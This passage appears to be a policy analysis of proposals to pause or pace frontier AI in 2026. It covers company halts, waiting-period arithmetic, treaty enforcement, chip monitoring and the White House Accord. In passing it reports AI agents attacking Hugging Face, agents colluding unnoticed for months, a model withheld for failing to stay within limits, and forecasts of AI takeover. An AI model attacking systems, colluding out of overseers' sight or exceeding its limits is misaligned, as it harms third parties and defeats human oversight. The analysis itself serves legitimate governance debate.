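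It is therefore too early to say that either company's halt produced lasting oversight. OpenAI's new monitoring has staff, money and a rule for stopping work, which is more than most of the military stand-downs produced. But it is only a few months old, it reports to the managers whose work it checks, and it did not stop the one serious breach it is publicly known to have detected in that time. An internal body can still be worth having, as the CDC's safety office shows, since it also reported to the head of the agency it oversaw. But Anthropic's abandoned pledge suggests that internal bodies are more vulnerable than outside ones when money or time runs short.

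### Control of the programs, and what the halts cost

Both companies kept control of their budgets, staff and schedules. Unlike Cruise's, OpenAI's halts did not turn into cancellations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its large training run and GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after the September halt ended. It also had products on sale throughout, which Cruise did not.

Neither company's halts applied to Google, Meta or any Chinese developer, so rivals could have overtaken them during a long halt. Neither company clearly lost its position after a few weeks. Investors also seemed unworried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the delay, but the same essay proposed new legislation, and a single day's trading is weak evidence of why people bought.

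OpenAI says that its security work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its August account gives no total, but estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (running of models) being monitored, though the share varies widely between workloads. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power and monitoring adds 20% to what each task needs, the company can do 1 / 1.2, or about 83%, as much work as before, a loss of about 17%. Over a year, this equals stopping the monitored work completely for about 61 days.

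On this estimate, the monitoring that resulted from OpenAI's summer halt will take up about four times as much working time each year as the two-week halt did. The comparison is rough, because not all of the company's computing goes into work that it monitors, and researchers waiting for a halt to end lose more than computing time. It still suggests that the monitoring is where to look for backsliding once the attention from an incident fades, because managers who want to save money will gain much more by trimming it than by avoiding another short pause.

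## What do these cases imply for proposals to pause frontier AI?

Anthropic's leaders will decide for themselves in January whether to begin training their next model. Most proposals for pausing or pacing AI would give part of that decision to a government agency or an international council. They would delay work for periods ranging from 60 days per model to several decades, and some leave unclear what conditions would have to be met before it could resume.

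### The six-month pause that never started

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments would impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk.

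No major developer paused. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Voluntary oversight still grew during those six months. In July seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. In September Anthropic published the scaling policy containing the pause pledge that it dropped in 2026. Public pressure can evidently produce commitments without a halt, though no regulator enforced these.

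The letter named nobody to check compliance, and six months was a round number, like the 60 days that flu researchers chose in 2012. Amodei (2026) objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers had little to study. Today's models can do both, and he thinks developers could learn a great deal from them.

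This is a good argument about alignment research, but a weaker one about oversight. Governments could have used 2023 to write a licensing law and start training inspectors, neither of which requires a dangerous model to examine. Such work takes years, as Los Alamos found with its criticality engineers.

### Proposals to slow down

The best-known proposals of 2026 come from inside the industry and ask for slower progress. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how the law could halt AI agents already in operation, reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments would need this capacity to slow development before they could pause it.

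Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. Amodei wrote the essay because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

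In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Lifland (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
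4. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The pace of development would depend on safety. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.

States could pass stricter laws, and obeying the federal one would not protect a company from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz notes with approval.

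Mandatory testing of this kind resembles FAA aircraft certification but could be more independent, because Amodei's licensed testers would come from outside the developer, while the FAA relies on Boeing's own employees for much of the work. The law would still have to settle who chooses and pays the testers, because a tester who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient.

### Proposals to stop

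Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and supports a stronger measure. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown, but if China proved determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

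If a pause is meant to start negotiations, the other side partly controls when work can restart. China could prolong the talks while its own developers caught up, so American officials would need to decide in advance how long to wait and what would count as failure. The H5N1 researchers had no such plan, and their 60-day pause stretched to a year while governments deliberated.

The most detailed plan for a long halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.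 Some well-known models were trained with more than the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they propose them because the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and a developer could then train it without anyone's approval. A limit on computing alone would therefore stop working well before the end of a pause that might last decades.

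Countries could lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible, but nobody could check them off like the FAA's list of repairs to the 737 MAX. A council led by the United States and China would decide, and both countries would have a great deal to gain or lose from the decision.

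The philosopher Nick Bostrom would accept more risk to avoid a long delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to heart surgery. The patient might die during the operation but will eventually die without it, so the question is when to operate. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop a very capable system quickly and then, once researchers can study the system itself, pause briefly before using it fully.

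A rough calculation shows why the pause would be short. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay helps people now alive only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Safety work on a new system might easily achieve that in its first months, but might not in its tenth year. Counting future generations would favour waiting longer, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a delay.

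Scher and colleagues object to waiting until late in development to pause. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Developers also cannot reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous capabilities, so they could pass the right moment for a late pause without noticing.

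| Proposal | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None beyond the date, though developers were to write safety protocols | Developers, or governments if they refused |
| Amodei's waiting period, 2026 | Using a new model to build better ones | 60 to 90 days per model at first | The time passes, unless an agency extends it | A qualified agency |
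| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI research and development | Until talks succeed or fail | A deal with China, or proof that none is possible | The United States, then the parties to a deal |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse | A council led by the United States and China |
| Bostrom | Full use of a very capable system | Short | More waiting costs more than it gains | Left open |

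### How much delay does a waiting period buy?

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times as fast as the one before, and a company must wait *w* days before using it. During the wait, researchers do *w* days of work at the old speed. They would have finished that work in *w*/*s* days with the new model, so each wait delays research by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

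This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast. With *s* = 1.5 and *w* = 60, the loss is 60 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations. The table gives the total delay over six generations for other values.

| Speed-up from each new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 1.5 times | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days |
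| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 3 times | 56 days | 240 days | 360 days |
| No progress at all during the wait | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) uses the most generous case, 84 days, to argue that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is hopelessly short. Häggström thinks companies should stop without waiting for their rivals, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

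*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. It assumes that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

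The simple formula comes close to the first figure, but partly by luck, since nobody knows the right speed-up or number of generations. For the 14-day wait it gives 28 days, well below 37. The formula assumes every day of waiting adds the same delay, while in the fuller model the first days add more than later ones. One likely reason is that a long wait slows the whole process, so the model in use falls less far behind than it otherwise would.

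Lifland reports similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates do not independently confirm the others, because both sets rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, and that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027.

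The underlying dates are far less certain than the delays. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the same group's model and expects AI to start outperforming top experts in February 2029. Changing one assumption, about how fast AI gets better at judging which research is valuable, moves that date to June 2027. This 20-month difference is several times the delay from any waiting period now under discussion.

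Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposed wait would add less time than that. With a speed-up of 1.5 and six generations of models, a one-year delay requires a wait of about 183 days per model, and a two-year delay requires a full year per model. His proposed law would let an agency extend the wait that far, but the agency would face heavy pressure not to.

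The 60-day wait is easier to justify as time for testing. SecureBio took 18 days to assess one kind of risk from GPT-6.2 Astra, so 60 days could be enough to assess several, including some that appear only when a model works for a long time. Sixty days would not be long enough to hire and train people, so most of the preparation would have to happen before the wait begins, as it does before the Department of Energy's readiness reviews.

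#### Making the wait enforceable

An inspector would have to know when a pause began and whether the company had complied with it. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer file a hash of the model with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's exact weights, so the developer could not substitute another version unnoticed. The wait before internal deployment would start at ten days and might rise to 90. During that time, staff could test the model and continue training it, but could not otherwise use it. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early.

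Letting training continue avoids a backlog of better methods that the company would apply all at once afterwards, but it also lets the model get stronger while the testers are examining an earlier version. Because the clock runs out on a fixed date, a company that learned of a serious fault on day 59 could go ahead on day 61 unless the agency intervened. Requiring the testers' approval as well would prevent this.

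Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add a requirement that the public use a model for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Millions of users would find faults that company testers miss, and companies could not keep their best models to themselves. But the rule would also push companies to release models quickly, even when they might be dangerous. OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra if its tests suggested that the model would not stay within its limits.

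A government could instead cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into improving capabilities. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run. A cap has the same advantages as the FAA's limit on 737 production, but it needs better accounting than Los Alamos had during its stand-down, because an AI company could find it hard, or inconvenient, to separate capability research from safety research and customer service.

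The scope of a halt can matter more than its length. Other research continues during Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

### What inspectors could ground

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because every aircraft is registered, parks at an airport and needs a certificate to fly. Interior could stop deepwater drilling because a floating rig is hard to hide and each well needs a permit. By contrast, an AI model is a file that a company can copy, and the riskiest work may take place inside the company before any product exists. Even OpenAI's staff took months to notice that its agents were working together.

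The laboratory cases are a closer comparison, but they show different problems with enforcing a pause. NIH controls biologists through their grants, but the largest AI developers do not depend on grants. Biologists who broke the 1974 moratorium would have exposed themselves by publishing, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret. Los Alamos moved some tests to other sites during its stand-down, and a multinational AI company could move its work to other countries unless the order covered its staff and rented computers everywhere.

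Chips are the part of AI most like an aircraft fleet. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make and which use a lot of electricity. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that governments would need every large cluster of chips in a monitored data centre, records of where new chips go, and limits on research that would undermine the system if they wanted to restrain AI. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

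Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas, that few people can now advance the frontier, and that AI will probably automate much of the work. As long as these experts number only in the thousands or tens of thousands, inspectors can interview them and protect those who report violations. Automation would make interviews less useful, because a company could do forbidden research with very few people. Inspectors would then depend even more on monitoring chips.

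A government could build most of this system without pausing anything, and it would have to do so before a pause, because it can't enforce a halt that nobody can check. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues for a pause or drastic slowdown within six to 12 months and asks outside researchers to lay the groundwork now by measuring AI progress, how far companies have automated their research, and how they divide their computing power. The FAA has audited Boeing's factories for decades and still struggled to find repeated faults in the agency's own database, so a new inspectorate should expect a slow start.

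### Would rivals overtake a developer that paused?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It could take longer, because a follower learns partly by copying the leader, and a halted leader gives it less and less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the catch-up time as the original lead multiplied by (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research.

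1. Suppose the lead is six months and *u* = 3.9, which means that copying provides about 80% of the follower's progress.
2. The multiplier is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2.
3. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up.

Gan calculated the 80% from the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up in an AI Futures Project example. Nobody has measured how much followers actually copy. If they do most of their own research, the catch-up time is close to the original lead. In a version where the follower also has as much computing power as the leader, catching up takes only 4.4 months.

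On any of these figures, a leader can halt for a few weeks without losing its lead, which fits what happened to OpenAI in 2026. The Cruise case illustrates the risk of longer halts. A country that paused its AI industry for a year would need its rivals to pause too.

A waiting period in one country could also backfire. In Gan's model, such a rule makes the leader's own development safer but increases the risk to the world, because it slows the leader most near the end, when models are strongest, and lets a less careful follower catch up then. This is an argument for including other countries, or at least for spreading the delay over the whole period of development.

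#### An agreement with a clock

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each will worry that the other is cheating. The danger grows during the pause because companies keep installing chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 if it resumed after two. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating faster each year, at greater expense.

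In the main example, the agreement is worth keeping for both countries until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers, and it suggests that a pause meant to last for years should limit the supply of new chips as well as their use, or include reviews that become more frequent over time.

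Gan's estimates of the benefit are even more sensitive. If both countries race, the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe, a figure that follows from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic example. A joint 24-month pause cuts the risk to 7% if the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it cannot, the risk falls only to 79%, because the less careful country eventually finishes its own system. In that case, two years of safety research would achieve little unless both countries used the results. Amodei and the treaty's supporters want cooperation with China, but they disagree about how much depends on it. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows.

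### Other objections

After a pause, developers would restart with more chips and untried ideas, and could quickly make up much of the lost time. A fast restart would also be dangerous, for the same reasons that chemical plants have accidents at start-up. The usual reply is that safety researchers would have had the same extra months, so developers would know more about how to control each level of capability when they reached it. That is true only if safety work actually continues during the halt. Restarting in stages, with a small training run before a large one, as OpenAI did in August, would also help.

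Others fear instead that AI progress would never recover from a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a wave of investment, and that a pause would turn into a long decline once investors lost confidence. The cases of USAID's contractors and Cruise show that funders and specialists do leave during a halt. But Cruise had no revenue, while AI companies could keep selling their current models under most of these proposals. The risk of a lasting decline is small for a 60-day wait but serious for a ban of unknown length, which would destroy the value of factories and data centres that investors are still paying for.

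Supporters of a pause also disagree about what to do with the time. Amodei hopes that a year or two of alignment research would be enough. The AI Futures Project doubts it, and Scher and colleagues expect that even five years might not suffice. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which negotiation can't settle. A government could still begin with work that is useful however hard alignment proves to be, such as testing shutdown systems, securing model weights and training inspectors. The military stand-downs produced little partly because commanders filled the time with talks and left staffing and maintenance for later.

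Smaller companies complain instead that strict rules protect the leading firms. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused him of seeking regulatory capture, and a start-up would find embedded evaluators and months of testing much harder to afford than Anthropic would. Limiting the rules to models more capable than any before them answers most of this complaint, since only the leading firms build such models. The 2020 aviation law suggests a further protection, because it made regulators publish requirements that every manufacturer could read instead of settling terms privately with Boeing.

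The treaty would give governments new powers to track chips and question researchers, which an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They may be right, but the inspectors would still need limits. If the pause had no end date, governments would also hold these powers indefinitely.

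### What the White House Accord puts in place

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord does not provide for a pause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should control and monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems the team and auditor find.

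The two-page accord creates no legal duties and sets no dates. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Axios included "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December.

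| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee |

These preparations are useful because most institutions that paused in earlier decades had to create their review bodies during the halt, while these companies would already have theirs. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Since each company writes its own standards, an auditor could confirm that a company follows them without assessing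 whether they are strict enough.

The largest gap is that nobody outside a company can refuse a restart. As Mascellino describes the accord, auditors report to the board committee, and the committee must make sure the company fixes the problems. Neither has a stated power to halt training or keep it halted. A board can overrule its managers, but it answers to shareholders who lose money while the computers are idle. An auditor who objected could resign, and the company could hire another.

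The government's powers are unclear. Executive Order 14,409, signed earlier in 2026, recognises the risks of frontier models and agents. According to *The Law of Stop*, it does not specify who may order a company to stop using a model, and it explicitly does not require approval before release. OpenAI nevertheless delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Informal pressure can therefore produce a halt, but the company does not know what will end it, and officials can drop the matter without explanation.

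Amodei's proposed law would fill much of this gap by letting the government block training and internal use. Lifland supports this power but expects bitter arguments over each decision, because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor. The FAA faced the same difficulty in judging Boeing's quality, and it never published a threshold. A law could reduce the problem by listing a few things that inspectors can test, such as whether a shutdown works and whether a model can reach the internet. It could also keep the work stopped until a named official certifies that the company has passed. The Nunn-McCurdy Act similarly requires certification by the Secretary of Defense, though Sentinel shows that an official may sign without good evidence.

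An international pause would need a similar power that no single country could cancel. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes two designs from earlier work. In one, countries respond to violations with sanctions or refer them to the UN Security Council, which acts slowly and gives China and the United States a veto. In the other, each country holds digital keys to the others' AI data centres and can halt development by withholding its keys. A restart would then need every country's consent, but governments would have to trust the locks, and a country could threaten to withhold its keys in an unrelated dispute.

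None of this will be ready when Anthropic makes its decision in January, possibly before its board committee has met under the accord.
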